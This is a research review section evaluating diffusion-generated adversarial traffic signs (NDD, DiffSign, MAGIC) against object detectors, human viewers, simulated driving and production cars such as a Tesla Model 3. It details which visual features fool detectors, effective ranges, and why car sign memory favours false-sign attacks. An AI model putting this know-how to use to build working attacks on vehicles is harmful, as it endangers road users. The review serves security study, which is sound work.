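Some of the best evidence on visible cues comes from experiments that change one feature at a time. The table lists the success rates that Ma and colleagues measured for such signs made with DiffSign, alongside the detection rates of the prompt-only images, averaged over three generators and five detectors.

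| Feature changed | DiffSign | Prompt-only images |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 62% | 63% |
| Colour | 69% | 81% |
| Pattern | 71% | 67% |
| Text | 82% | 79% |
| All four | 54% | 22% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors rely more on shape and colour, and people more on text. (They write that removing shape and colour "significantly increases" the success rate, but their figures can support the conclusion only if the rate falls.) The evidence is good for shape, because removing it gave the lowest success rate of any single feature in both columns. It is weaker for colour, because removing it made the least difference in the prompt-only images. DiffSign's rates come from three signs per kind of prompt, with no baseline for unaltered signs, so a two-point gap between colour and pattern is not meaningful.

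Detectors therefore use some of the cues that people use, and a picture that keeps a few of them is more likely to succeed. This explains part of the success of images with one changed feature, but not DiffSign's 54% success rate with none of the four features left. In that case, the optimisation may have found other cues, visible or not.

The lettering results are puzzling on this account. Changing the text made little difference to the detectors in either test, but in the comparison by Ma and colleagues, prompt-only signs that kept the word "STOP" did much better than those without it. This is probably because the word remained mainly in pictures where the generator had also failed to follow other parts of the prompt, so those pictures may also have been redder or more octagonal. Painting out the word in some of the pictures and running the detector again would show how much the lettering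 itself contributes.

For classifiers, one experiment comes closer to comparing faint cues with visible ones. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make pictures of one kind of object that classifiers would mistake for another. They compared their method with an earlier one that only adds the surrogate's feedback to the denoising steps. The earlier method's picture looks almost the same as it would without the feedback, so any effect comes from a faint pattern. NatADiff's prompt names both objects, which adds visible parts of the wrong one to the picture.

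With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a standard pixel attack on photographs produced an average error rate of 7% on eight other classifiers, barely above the 6% for untouched photographs. The rate was 39% for the method that uses only the surrogate's feedback and 64% for NatADiff. The published averages are higher because they include the surrogate. In this test, NatADiff chose a wrong class similar to the right one. When wrong classes were chosen at random, its error rate was still higher than that of the method using only the surrogate's feedback, at 52% compared with 31%.

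Visible cues may not account for all of NatADiff's lead, because the method also repeats some of the denoising steps and averages the surrogate's feedback over several transformed copies of the picture, and this averaging tends to cancel faint patterns. Any wrong label counted as a success, and the main comparison doesn't show how often the classifiers misclassified ordinary pictures from the same generator. Still, a lead of more than 20 points is hard to explain if images transfer because of faint patterns.

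Collins and colleagues draw on research into natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that several classifiers get wrong. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail to recognise a shark lying on sand. Many collections of photographs contain the same association, so separate models can learn it even when they are trained on different photographs. If the same explanation applies to stop signs, a coloured plate on a post at a street corner would be enough for a model to predict the label "stop sign". Sato and colleagues reject a similar explanation for their own images, mainly because of the robustified-classifier test, but that test is too weak to rule it out.

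Even patterns optimised for transfer can be partly recognisable. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes single patterns that mislead CLIP models when added to almost any picture. Many of them resemble buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. The study suggests that this comes from CLIP's tendency to blend concepts, but this is a hypothesis. The finding is relevant here because many generators take their text guidance from CLIP. It also shows that people can see a cue even when it looks strange to them.

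### What the generator knows

DiffSign's results with Chinese speed limit signs suggest that the attack needs information about the object. The improvement from using a picture of the real sign could come from the sign's shape and colours or from any non-robust features it has, because the picture would supply both. The result also makes it less likely that detectors accept just any odd sign, because then what the generator had learned about the real sign would hardly matter.

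Sato and colleagues, who did the original work on the NDD attack, write that their experiments are not enough to settle the root causes, and that the method for separating robust from non-robust features was not designed for generated pictures. Some later papers repeat the explanation by non-robust features without this uncertainty. Xing and colleagues, for example, write that the attack's success agrees with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. Ma and colleagues, writing in 2025, were no more certain than Sato and colleagues.

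## Studies of what people see in the images

A picture that a detector labels a stop sign is adversarial only if people don't see a stop sign in it, so detection rates alone can't show whether a picture is adversarial. Two teams have therefore asked people what they see in false road signs made with diffusion models. Both found that most people don't accept the altered signs as stop signs, but the answers depend heavily on the choice of pictures and the wording of the question.

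### The original user study

Sato and colleagues recruited 82 English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a service that finds participants for online research. For each picture, the participants answered yes or no to whether a named object was in it. They saw three real photographs of the object first, then three pictures for each prompt from DeepFloyd IF, and then three for each prompt from BigSleep. At least one of the five detectors had reported the object in every generated picture. These are the shares of "yes" answers for the real photographs and the DeepFloyd IF pictures:

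| Picture | Stop sign | Fire hydrant | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 65% | 88% | 82% |
| Plain prompt | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| Shape changed | 19% | 1% | 7% |
| Colour changed | 11% | 31% | 14% |
| Text changed | 7% | – | – |
| Pattern changed | 25% | 48% | 2% |
| All features changed | 8% | 2% | 7% |

For stop signs, the word mattered most to human recognition. Changing it lowered recognition from 56% to 7%, about as much as changing all four features did, but hardly affected the detectors. For hydrants, the shape mattered most, and a painted pattern made little difference. Real hydrants come in many colours, so people have little reason to reject a painted one, and a detector that labels it a hydrant is probably right.

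The answers for ordinary pictures are harder to explain. More than a third of the answers for real stop signs were "no". Careless clicking is unlikely to be the main reason, because random answers would also have raised the lowest recognition rates, which were as low as 1%. Sato and colleagues describe recognition of the plain-prompt pictures as similar to that of real photographs, which is roughly true for stop signs but not for hydrants (57% versus 88%) or horses (59% versus 82%).

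More likely, many participants were judging whether the picture looked real. The questionnaire was titled "AI Images' Realism Survey", and Ma and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, give its core question as "Do you think there is a real [Sign Type] in this image?" The results for horses also fit this explanation. DeepFloyd IF probably ignored the request for a different shape and drew ordinary horses, yet only 7% of the answers for these pictures were "yes". Participants more likely found the horses artificial than failed to see them.

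A "no" could therefore mean "I don't see a stop sign" or "I see a stop sign, but a fake one". Both sets of pictures came from the same generator and should look about equally artificial, so the fall from 56% to 7% shows that the changed word affected people's answers. But the study doesn't distinguish people who saw no stop sign from those who saw one with the wrong word on it.

### Putting 88% and 93% together

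The abstract of the study by Sato and colleagues reports an 88% detection rate and stealth "to 93% of human subjects". Both figures are for DeepFloyd IF's stop signs with changed text, but the 88% is an average over 50 pictures and five detectors, while the 93% comes from people's answers about three pictures. Neither figure measures how often a detector reports a stop sign when a person looking at the same picture does not.

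If both rates held for the same pictures, people would see a stop sign in only 7% of cases, so between 81% and 88% of cases would count as successful attacks. But it is doubtful that three pictures can represent all 50. The three had to be pictures in which a detector had reported a stop sign, which hardly narrowed the choice, since Faster R-CNN alone reported one in 48 of the 50. Sato and colleagues don't explain how they chose three from those that qualified. More participants would not have helped much, because the sample would still have been three pictures.

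Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, measured how much the choice of images can affect results. They used older adversarial images, abstract patterns that a program had evolved until a classifier gave them a confident label. For ten labels, they compared two sets of patterns and asked people to choose the best of four labels for each. People agreed with the classifier well above chance for one set and below chance for the other. The researchers had deliberately picked the best and worst examples, so the gap is about as large as selection could produce. Nobody knows whether the three stop signs were typical, but testing twenty or thirty would have reduced the doubt with little extra work.

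### The two DiffSign studies

Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about signs made with DiffSign and with earlier methods. Besides the question about a "real" sign, they asked, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" The table gives the share of "yes" answers. FTE, like SIB, is a pixel-based attack.

| Picture | A real sign | Likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90% | not reported |
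| NDD without "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | not reported | 14% |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |

Ordinary signs scored much higher here (90%) than the real stop signs did in the original study (65%), apparently with the same question. The difference must come from the pictures, the participants or the way the researchers introduced the survey, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between the two.

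In this study, most people accepted NDD signs with the word "STOP" as real, so a detector that reports a stop sign in them is mostly right. In the digital test, the detectors reported one in only 46% of scenes, less often than people did. Without the word, the detectors' rate (15%) was also below the human rate (26%). An attack needs detectors to report a stop sign more often than people do, and DiffSign is the only one of these methods with a wide gap in that direction (83% for detectors and 21% for people). The comparison is rough because the detectors had to find small, tilted signs in cluttered scenes.

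The answers about daily life are harder to interpret. NDD signs with "STOP" scored highest, presumably because stop signs are common. An attacker who wants to avoid attention needs a picture that people consider ordinary and don't take for a sign. Ma and colleagues don't report how often people gave both answers. If everyone answered both questions about the same pictures, the share who gave both answers is between 20% and 41% for DiffSign. For NDD it is at most 18% without the word and 32% with it. DiffSign is probably better than plain prompting on this measure, but most people thought its pictures were unlikely to appear in daily life.

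That question also has no baseline. A real advertisement or piece of graffiti, cut out and shown on a screen, might score 90% or 50%. DiffSign's 41% would be poor against a baseline of 90% but quite good against one of 50%.

In a separate study, Ma and colleagues showed 100 people their hand-checked DiffSign stop signs with particular features removed, three for each kind of prompt. The shares of people who recognised a stop sign were:

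| Feature changed | DeepFloyd IF, prompt only | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 19% | 35% |
| Colour | 11% | 28% |
| Text | 7% | 19% |
| Pattern | 25% | 37% |
| All four | 8% | 16% |

The rates for DiffSign are higher throughout, but the four single features rank in the same order in both columns. Text matters most to people, followed by colour, shape and pattern. With so few pictures, only text's first place seems fairly secure. Even that may depend on the participants, since children and people who don't read English might rely more on the red octagon.

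This study also comes closer to a joint rate, the share of pictures that fool a detector but not people, because Ma and colleagues tested the same signs on both. With all four features changed, the detector reported a stop sign in 54% of scenes and 16% of people recognised one, so the attack fooled the detector but not people in at least 38% of cases. With only the text changed, the minimum is 63%. These are the best figures available, though they probably apply only to the surrogate.

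The high figure for changed text may also overstate the difference between people and detectors. A red octagon with the wrong word is not, strictly speaking, a stop sign, and people with time to read it will say so. Some of them might still stop for it at a junction. Drivers who know no Spanish can usually tell that a Mexican stop sign, a red octagon with the word "ALTO", means they should stop.

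### Other ways of asking

People who answer "no" to a yes-or-no question may still see a resemblance. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 200 people 48 of the abstract patterns described above and asked them to guess which of two labels a classifier had assigned, with the wrong label taken at random from another pattern. People picked the classifier's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, although earlier researchers had called some images of this kind unrecognisable to people.

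Dujmović and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that people agreed with the classifier much less often when they had more labels to choose from. With all 48 labels available, people picked the classifier's label about 10% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. In a new experiment with four labels, agreement was 50% when the wrong labels were random. It fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, when the objects named by the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, such as an orange curve. People seem to have made sensible guesses from colour and outline.

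Neither study used diffusion images, but both are relevant to how to test them. The share of people who identify an image as a stop sign will tend to be low if they are asked "Is this a real stop sign?" and high if they are asked "Is this a stop sign or a kite?" An open question, such as "What is this?", would avoid both problems. A follow-up question about which road sign the picture most resembles would show whether a visible likeness remains, which would also help to explain why the images transfer.

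Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, designed a more careful procedure for edited photographs. They exclude people who fail tests of colour vision, comprehension or attention. In their study of DiffAttack, 50 of the 85 people invited remained. Each participant rates 50 real and 50 adversarial photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passes only if the average ratings for real and adversarial photographs are reliably within 0.2 of each other. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which may only mean that the study was too small.

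None of the six attacks they tested on a total of 346 people came close to passing. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models:

| Diffusion attack | Photographs that fooled the classifier | Rating of adversarial images | Rating of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

The classifier had adversarial training, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than usual. Even so, the results cast doubt on the image-quality scores in the classifier studies. On a measure closely related to FID, the best of the six attacks was a colour-changing one that people found easiest to spot, and AdvPP, which people found hardest to spot, was the worst. (Part of this may be an artefact, because such measures tend to penalise small sets and AdvPP produced the fewest images.)

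People also gave real photographs lower ratings when the adversarial ones were more convincing. So it is normal for people to doubt real pictures when they are judging realism, which fits the 65% for real stop signs. The question "modified or real" doesn't suit a false sign, because it has no original photograph. The screening, graded answers and larger set of pictures would suit a study of false signs.

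### Three meanings of "stealthy"

Researchers use "stealthy" to mean that people don't read a picture as the sign, that they don't notice it, or that they notice it without becoming suspicious. Sato and colleagues measured only whether people read the picture as the sign, and the apparent emphasis on "real" made even that measurement less clear. Ma and colleagues also roughly measured suspicion with the question about daily life. Neither team measured whether people would notice the pictures, because participants had been told to look at them.

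Claims that physical attacks are stealthy are often untested. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, found 20 papers that described their physical attacks as natural or stealthy. Eleven had no experiment to support the claim, and five had tested it on people. Li and colleagues then had 126 people rate, on a five-point scale, how natural cars with adversarial paint looked in simulated pictures. The highest-rated attack averaged 2.77, compared with 3.93 for unpainted cars. Ratings were higher at greater distances and in brighter light, and the viewing angle could change which of two attacks looked more natural. People who see a sign from a single view on a screen may therefore misjudge how suspicious it looks from the road.

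Drivers may not notice such a picture. Saryazdi, Bak and Campos (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults*, had 64 people drive a simulator past a bus shelter while judging whether their car would fit between two rows of parked vehicles. Sometimes a person stood at the shelter, and sometimes the same person appeared on a large advertisement there. Immediately afterwards, many drivers couldn't pick out the person they had passed, and they did worse when the person was on the advertisement. This suggests many drivers could miss a strange poster, though the task was deliberately demanding and drivers may look harder at things that resemble road signs.

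Researchers can also ask people what they would do as drivers. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), a study of attacks on systems that control a car's distance from the one ahead, participants reported whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control. For printed patches, the takeover rate was 80%. Those patches were not diffusion images, but this question is more relevant to road safety than whether a picture looks realistic.

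Nobody seems to have studied what people see in false signs made by diffusion models. In a simulator or on a closed track, researchers could record where drivers look, whether they brake and whether they override the car, then ask them what they saw without first mentioning signs. The study would need to test both brief and longer viewing, because a driver has only a few seconds, while a police officer or road worker can stop and look. It would also need real stop signs, ordinary posters and equally odd signs that detectors ignore for comparison, because drivers might slow down for any strange object beside a junction.

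## Printed images, road scenes and simulated driving

In the original NDD test, the detectors received each generated picture as a file, often with the sign filling much of the frame. To be used on a road, the picture would have to be printed, which would shift its colours. The print would then fill only a small part of a camera's view, at an angle and in changing light. Until someone has tested these steps, detection rates for image files are weak evidence of what a moving car would detect.

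### NDD pictures in road scenes

Xing and colleagues separated the effect of the surroundings from that of size. They pasted the released NDD stop-sign pictures into a street photograph and into an empty black frame, at the same position and size, then ran YOLOv5 on both. The pictures came from fifteen kinds of prompt, each with at least one feature changed.

The detection rate was generally lower in the street than in the empty black frame, regardless of which features the prompt had changed or whether the pictures came from Stable Diffusion or Midjourney. The overall rate appears to have been 37% in the empty frame and between 12% and 17% in three different scenes. If so, the surroundings alone prevented more than half of the detections made in the empty frame. A black frame is an easier background than any real road because it contains nothing else to detect and gives the picture a clear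 outline.

Whether a picture succeeded also depended on where it was placed. When Xing and colleagues put three pictures into three scenes, four of the nine combinations reached the confidence threshold of 0.5. YOLOv5 detected one picture with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but did not detect it at all in another. They then tested the four successful combinations at nine positions and four sizes. Large pictures got similar scores at every position, but the scores of small ones varied greatly with position, in ways that differed between pictures and scenes. A distant sign is small in the camera's view and its background changes as the car approaches, so detection is probably least predictable early in the approach, when the car would have the most time to react.

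For their main test, Xing and colleagues used six photographs from car-mounted cameras facing different directions and placed the NDD pictures in them at random. The table gives the share of pictures in which each detector reported a stop sign, averaged over the six scenes. The last row shows results for pictures made with their own method, MAGIC.

| Pictures | YOLOv5 | RT-DETR | YOLOv10 | Average |
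|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDD, shape changed | 16% | 26% | 9% | 17% |
| NDD, colour changed | 10% | 45% | 9% | 21% |
| NDD, text changed | 42% | 62% | 28% | 44% |
| NDD, pattern changed | 44% | 60% | 27% | 44% |
| NDD, all four changed | 5% | 14% | 3% | 7% |
| MAGIC | 80% | 91% | 82% | 84% |

Colour mattered much more in the road scenes than in the original test. In the original test, Stable Diffusion 2's pictures did about as well with a changed colour as with changed text. In the road scenes, pictures with a changed colour did less than half as well as those with changed text. The two tests used different detectors, but a likely reason is that lettering and fine patterns are hard to make out in a small picture, which leaves shape and colour as the main cues. If so, the pictures that do best in a scene are those that may still be red octagons, which are also the ones a driver is most likely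 to take for a stop sign at a distance.

Many of the successes were well above the confidence threshold. When Xing and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 in one scene, the average success rate fell from 44% to 29% for pictures with changed text, and from about 8% to about 3% for those with every feature changed. A carmaker could therefore reduce the problem, but not remove it, by requiring more confidence, though the system would then miss some real signs.

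### Why NDD scored so low in the DiffSign comparison

The re-test helps to explain why Ma and colleagues found lower success rates for NDD signs than Sato and colleagues had. In Ma and colleagues' digital comparison, signs with the word "STOP" succeeded in only 46% of scenes, and signs without it in 15%. Sato and colleagues had reported 68% to 88% for signs with changed text.

The two re-tests got quite similar results on YOLOv5, the only detector they both used. Xing and colleagues found a rate of 42% for pictures with changed text, whether or not the generator had removed the word "STOP", and Ma and colleagues found 40% for signs that kept the word. The rate was 5% for Xing and colleagues' pictures with every feature changed and 8% for Ma and colleagues' signs without "STOP". The two teams used different backgrounds and sorted the pictures differently, so the match may be partly luck. Still,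 the match makes it unlikely that Ma and colleagues got a low result for NDD simply by running it badly.

The results in road scenes make it more likely that pasting the signs into scenes, and not only sorting them by lettering, caused much of the fall from the original rates. Ma and colleagues shrank the signs to between 60 and 150 pixels across and tilted them by up to 15 degrees. Nobody has measured the effects of pasting and lettering together on one set of images. Doing so would only require sorting the released images by eye and pasting them in at several sizes.

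DiffSign also had an advantage in that comparison. While optimising an image, it repeatedly transforms it and inserts it into a real background before running the surrogate, so the search favours images that remain effective after these changes. NDD images are made without this step. Some of the benefit of optimisation may therefore be resistance to small size, tilt and clutter, rather than a closer resemblance to what the detector recognises as a stop sign.

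### MAGIC's own images

MAGIC uses a language model as three agents. The first writes a prompt for the image generator, the second chooses where to place the generated picture in a given photograph, and the third runs the detector on the result and suggests changes. The cycle repeats until the detector's confidence and a naturalness score are both high enough.

Much of MAGIC's success came from the detector's feedback. In the two scenes where Xing and colleagues tested the parts separately, the prompt-writing agent alone succeeded 3% and 1% of the time. Adding the choice of position raised this to 5% in both scenes, while adding the detector's feedback instead raised it to 45% and 50%. The complete system reached 81% and 84%. MAGIC resembles a query attack because it uses feedback from the detector it targets, so its success rates are not evidence of transfer.

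They also don't measure how many adversarial images it makes, because no step checks whether people would see a stop sign. The first agent is instructed to produce something that people would see as abstract art, but the naturalness score, which another language model assigns, covers only the picture's position and size in the scene. A system that keeps revising a prompt until an object detector finds a stop sign could easily end up with a picture of one, as DiffSign tended to do without its similarity term, so the 84% is best read as an upper limit.

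Xing and colleagues also printed some pictures and photographed them in real scenes. Detection confidence was generally lower than for the digital versions, though the MAGIC pictures they show still fooled all three detectors. They also printed one typical successful NDD picture for each kind of prompt, and confidence fell considerably for all of these, by an amount that varied with the location. They give example photographs but no success rates, so their results show that printing can weaken an image but not how often it makes an attack fail. They did no tests at night or in bad weather. Sato and colleagues had more success with printed images, as a Tesla detected 73% of theirs as stop signs, but they had selected those images for high confidence.

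### DiffSign outdoors

Ma and colleagues printed DiffSign signs as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors at several angles, from 30 metres away up to close range. Their camera had the same focal length and resolution as those used with Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system. They filmed in sunlight (about 18,000 lux), under cloud (7,000 lux) and at night (80 lux). They measured the share of video frames in which the detector reported the intended sign.

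| Sign | Sun | Cloud | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| Speed limit, 5 km/h | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

Ma and colleagues report an overall success rate of 83.3%. The average for the stop sign alone is about 69%, so the speed limit sign raises the overall figure a lot. Their main detector, YOLOv5, was also the surrogate, so these results show how well the attack works when printed and viewed at different distances and in different light, but are not evidence of transfer.

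At night, the false stop sign failed mostly at longer distances. Ma and colleagues suggest that the poster was hard to see, but the speed limit poster was the same size and was barely affected, so darkness can't be the whole explanation. The two signs look different, and the stop-sign detector was trained on COCO, while the speed-limit detector was trained on TT100K, a collection of Chinese street scenes with many types of traffic sign. Testing real signs in the same light would show whether the stop-sign detector is generally poor at night or whether darkness specifically weakens this attack.

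One weakness of the COCO tests is that "stop sign" is the only road sign a detector can report. The speed limit tests avoid this weakness. Ma and colleagues trained their speed limit detectors on the 50 most common types of sign in TT100K, so the detectors had many other signs to choose from, and they still reported a limit of 5 km/h. Learning to tell signs apart evidently does not guarantee that a detector will resist such attacks. It is harder to judge how adversarial the posters were, because DiffSign needed a reference picture to work well on this sign, and a false sign that starts from a picture of the real one may keep its round shape and red rim.

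To test transfer in print, Ma and colleagues filmed the posters in sunlight from straight ahead and ran other detectors on the video. These are the shares of frames with a false stop sign:

| Detector | 5–10 m | 15–20 m | 25–30 m | Average, 0–30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 82% | 98% | 94% |
| YOLOv4 | 100% | 44% | 17% | 64% |
| YOLOv5 (surrogate) | 96% | 99% | 81% | 92% |
| YOLOv11 | 100% | 87% | 62% | 81% |
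| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mask R-CNN | 100% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| DETR | 100% | 96% | 97% | 99% |

The other six detectors average 89%, almost as high as the surrogate, YOLOv5. Within 10 metres, the false sign fooled every detector in nearly every frame. The detectors differ at longer range, especially YOLOv4, which Ma and colleagues suspect is poor at detecting small objects in general. That would make YOLOv4 less useful to a driver rather than more secure, but confirming it would again require filming a real stop sign from the same distances.

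For the speed limit sign, they tried one other detector, a Faster R-CNN also trained on TT100K. It reported the sign in 84% of frames. Oddly, the rate was lowest within 5 metres, at 53%, perhaps because the picture's unusual content becomes clearer close up or because the poster starts to leave the frame.

All these percentages are less precise than they look. One approach to a poster produces many nearly identical frames, so hundreds of frames may amount to only a few independent tests. YOLOv3's rate even rises from 82% at 15 to 20 metres to 98% at the longest range, which some detail of the filming may have caused. Small differences between detectors or distances shouldn't carry much weight.

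### The two results for DETR

DETR was the hardest detector to fool in the digital comparison, at 42%, but one of the easiest in print, at 99%.

Size is an unlikely cause, because DETR still detected the poster in 97% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, where it must have been a small part of the view. The unsuitable backgrounds in many of the COCO photographs are a more likely cause, since the posters stood outdoors. The re-test of NDD pictures gives this weak support. All its scenes were roads and RT-DETR was the easiest of the three detectors to fool, but RT-DETR is a different model from DETR.

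Much of the gap could also come from repetition in the printed test, which covered a single approach from straight ahead in good light. If a poster fools DETR there at all, it will probably do so in most frames and score close to 100%. The digital test's 42% is an average over 1,000 random combinations of background, size and angle, some easy and some hard. If so, 42% is the better estimate for an unknown location, though 99% is possible in a favourable one. Sorting the 1,000 digital scenes into streets and other settings would help to tell the two explanations apart.

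The figure for YOLOv4 moved in the opposite direction, from 79% in the digital test to 64% in print. Developers therefore can't rely on a ranking from digital tests to choose a safe detector.

### Simulated drives

A false detection matters on the road only if the car acts on it. To test whether it would, Ma and colleagues used PASS, a research platform for testing attacks on automated driving, with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. A simulated car drove towards each false stop sign ten times from randomly varied starting positions, and they counted the runs in which it stopped.

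The car stopped in all ten runs for DiffSign and in none for SIB or for NDD, with or without "STOP". Chance can't explain a difference that large. But ten runs are too few to show that DiffSign always works, because an attack that succeeds three-quarters of the time would still succeed in every run in about one of 18 such tests. The runs also differed only in where the car started, so they are more like repeats of one situation than trials on ten different roads.

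Ma and colleagues attribute the result mainly to detection range. The simulated car recognised SIB's sign only at close range, too late to affect the decision to stop, but recognised DiffSign's from much further away and over more frames. They found the same pattern with real posters and YOLOv3, the detector SIB's image was optimised against. DiffSign's sign worked from up to 30 metres away, and SIB's only from about 15.

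A simple calculation shows why those 15 metres matter. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. At 40 km/h (11 metres per second) and a fairly gentle 3 metres per second squared, this is about 21 metres, more than SIB's range and less than DiffSign's. A driving system may also wait for several detections in a row before it acts, which uses up more of the distance. A high share of successful frames is therefore not enough if most of them come at the end of the approach.

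The outdoor tests provide limited evidence about fast roads. By the same formula, a car braking gently can stop within 30 metres only from about 48 km/h or less. Ma and colleagues name sudden braking on a highway as one of the main dangers, but at 100 km/h a car covers 30 metres in just over a second. Their tests don't show whether a detector would report the poster from further away.

Surprisingly, the simulated car never stopped for an NDD sign with the word "STOP", although most people in the user study accepted these as real stop signs. Short range is a plausible explanation, but Ma and colleagues measured range only for SIB and DiffSign. The comparison also doesn't include a real stop sign. If the simulated car sometimes ignored real ones, the three zeros could be partly due to the car rather than the generated signs. The choice of detector matters too, because SIB's image had worked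 well only on YOLOv3 in the digital test.

PASS in its default configuration is one driving stack, with a particular detector, tracking method and set of rules for planning and braking. Another stack might need more detections before it acts, check a sign against a map, or brake earlier or later. Simulated camera images are also cleaner than those from a real camera behind a windscreen, and they lack the printer's colour errors. Ma and colleagues describe the stops as "unnecessary emergency stops", but the measure counts any stop as a success, whether the car slows gently at an empty junction or brakes hard in front of a lorry. Whether anyone would have been hurt depends on the traffic behind the car.

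Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* that earlier studies had generally tested academic sign-recognition models rather than the systems in cars on sale.

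## Tests on production vehicles

Three studies have tested printed images on production cars, with very different results. All three judged success by what the car displayed, but they tested different kinds of attack and counted different things.

| Attack | Made with a diffusion model? | Aim | Cars | What the researchers counted | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDD prints | Yes | Make a false sign appear | Tesla Model 3 | Images | 8 of 11 (73%) |
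| RP2, SIB and FTE | No | Hide a real sign | Four unnamed models | Combinations of attack and car | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| DiffSign posters | Yes | Make a false sign appear | Two unnamed brands | Passes by the car | 97% |

Much of the gap between 7% and the other two figures could come from the way cars store signs in memory, which makes false signs easier to create and real ones harder to hide.

### Eleven prints and one Tesla

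Sato and colleagues printed 11 NDD images on ordinary paper and showed them to the windscreen cameras of a Tesla Model 3. A stop sign appeared on the screen beside the driver's seat for eight of them. The team had no access to Tesla's software and had not adapted the images to it, so this is transfer to a closed commercial system. It is also the best evidence that the NDD attack works on models other than those trained on COCO.

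With only 11 images, the 95% confidence interval for the 73% success rate runs from about 43% to 90%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the team chose the images by detectors' confidence scores, especially YOLOv5's. YOLOv5 had reported a stop sign in only 3 of the 150 NDDA pictures whose prompts changed all four features, so most of the 11 prints probably kept some of the usual features, came from other generators or scored below the normal threshold. Because of this selection, the success rate for NDD images in general could be much lower than 73%.

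Sato and colleagues argue that the result can't be a coincidence, because the car accepted signs that were blue, purple or green, or had the wrong shape. This is a good argument that the Tesla wasn't just responding to red octagons. The car might still report a stop sign for many kinds of bold panel close to its camera. This test couldn't rule that out because, like the detector tests, it had no control pictures from prompts that don't name a stop sign.

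The prints were less reliable when the distance changed. Sato and colleagues conclude that the weakness may not be an immediate threat to fast-moving cars, but they don't rule out an effect on a moving car. They describe showing the prints to the camera rather than driving past them, and don't report that the car braked.

### Older attacks on four car models

In their study of commercial systems, Wang and colleagues ran what they call the first large-scale test of printed attacks on production cars. They chose three older attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these were the only hiding attacks that had already transferred to unfamiliar models in physical tests. Using each of two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, they made a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign for every attack. They tested the resulting 12 adversarial signs along with two ordinary ones.

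The four car models came from leading brands in the United States. The team estimated that the test covered at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. The team drove each car past the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the real sign.

The study reports results for 30 combinations of sign and car, and the attack worked in two of them. Twelve signs and four cars would make 48 combinations, but some of the cars presumably read only one of the two kinds of sign. In the original papers, the same attacks had average transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, or 51.6% overall. Those rates were measured on academic detectors, whereas this study measured whole drives past a sign. The FTE paper also reported success against a commercial car, but Wang and colleagues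 found that this did not generally carry over to the cars they tested.

Wang and colleagues repeated each combination three times. An attack that works half the time would succeed on all three passes in one test out of eight, so three successes in a row are not much evidence of a reliable attack. But none of the 30 combinations succeeded on some passes and failed on others. If many of the attacks had worked only some of the time, a few should have had such mixed results, so the outcomes seem to have been close to all or nothing. Wang and colleagues explain that testing 14 signs three times took more than two hours per car, and that many more passes would have meant testing under changing light.

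The 7% average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to any particular car, because it combines complete success on a small part of the sample with complete failure on the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that some systems from top brands can be much more vulnerable than academic models. The average is also imprecise because there are so few combinations, and many of them share a car or an attack. Treating the combinations as independent gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 21%.

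None of these attacks used a diffusion model or tried to make a false sign appear, so the result is not a failed replication of the Tesla test.

### Why memory helps false signs

While investigating the low success rate, Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it. The car still had the sign in memory 60 seconds later. Once the car has detected a sign, it stores the type and position until it no longer needs to react to the sign, for example because it has passed it. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation and found that it is common in commercial systems. The design is sensible because a sign may leave the camera's view before the car reaches the junction, and a lorry may block it on the way.

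Memory has opposite effects on the two kinds of attack. Suppose that a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that one detection is enough to store it. Let p be the probability that the attack works at any one of these moments. An appearing attack fails only if it fails every time, which has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(appearing attack succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A hiding attack has to work every time, because a single detection puts the real sign into memory:

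P(hiding attack succeeds) = pⁿ.

These are the results for 5 and 20 independent moments:

| Success at each moment (p) | Appearing, n = 5 | Appearing, n = 20 | Hiding, n = 5 | Hiding, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | over 99.9% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 59% | 12% |

With 20 moments to detect a sign, the car will probably store a false sign that its detector detects only 10% of the time, and an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time will probably fail.

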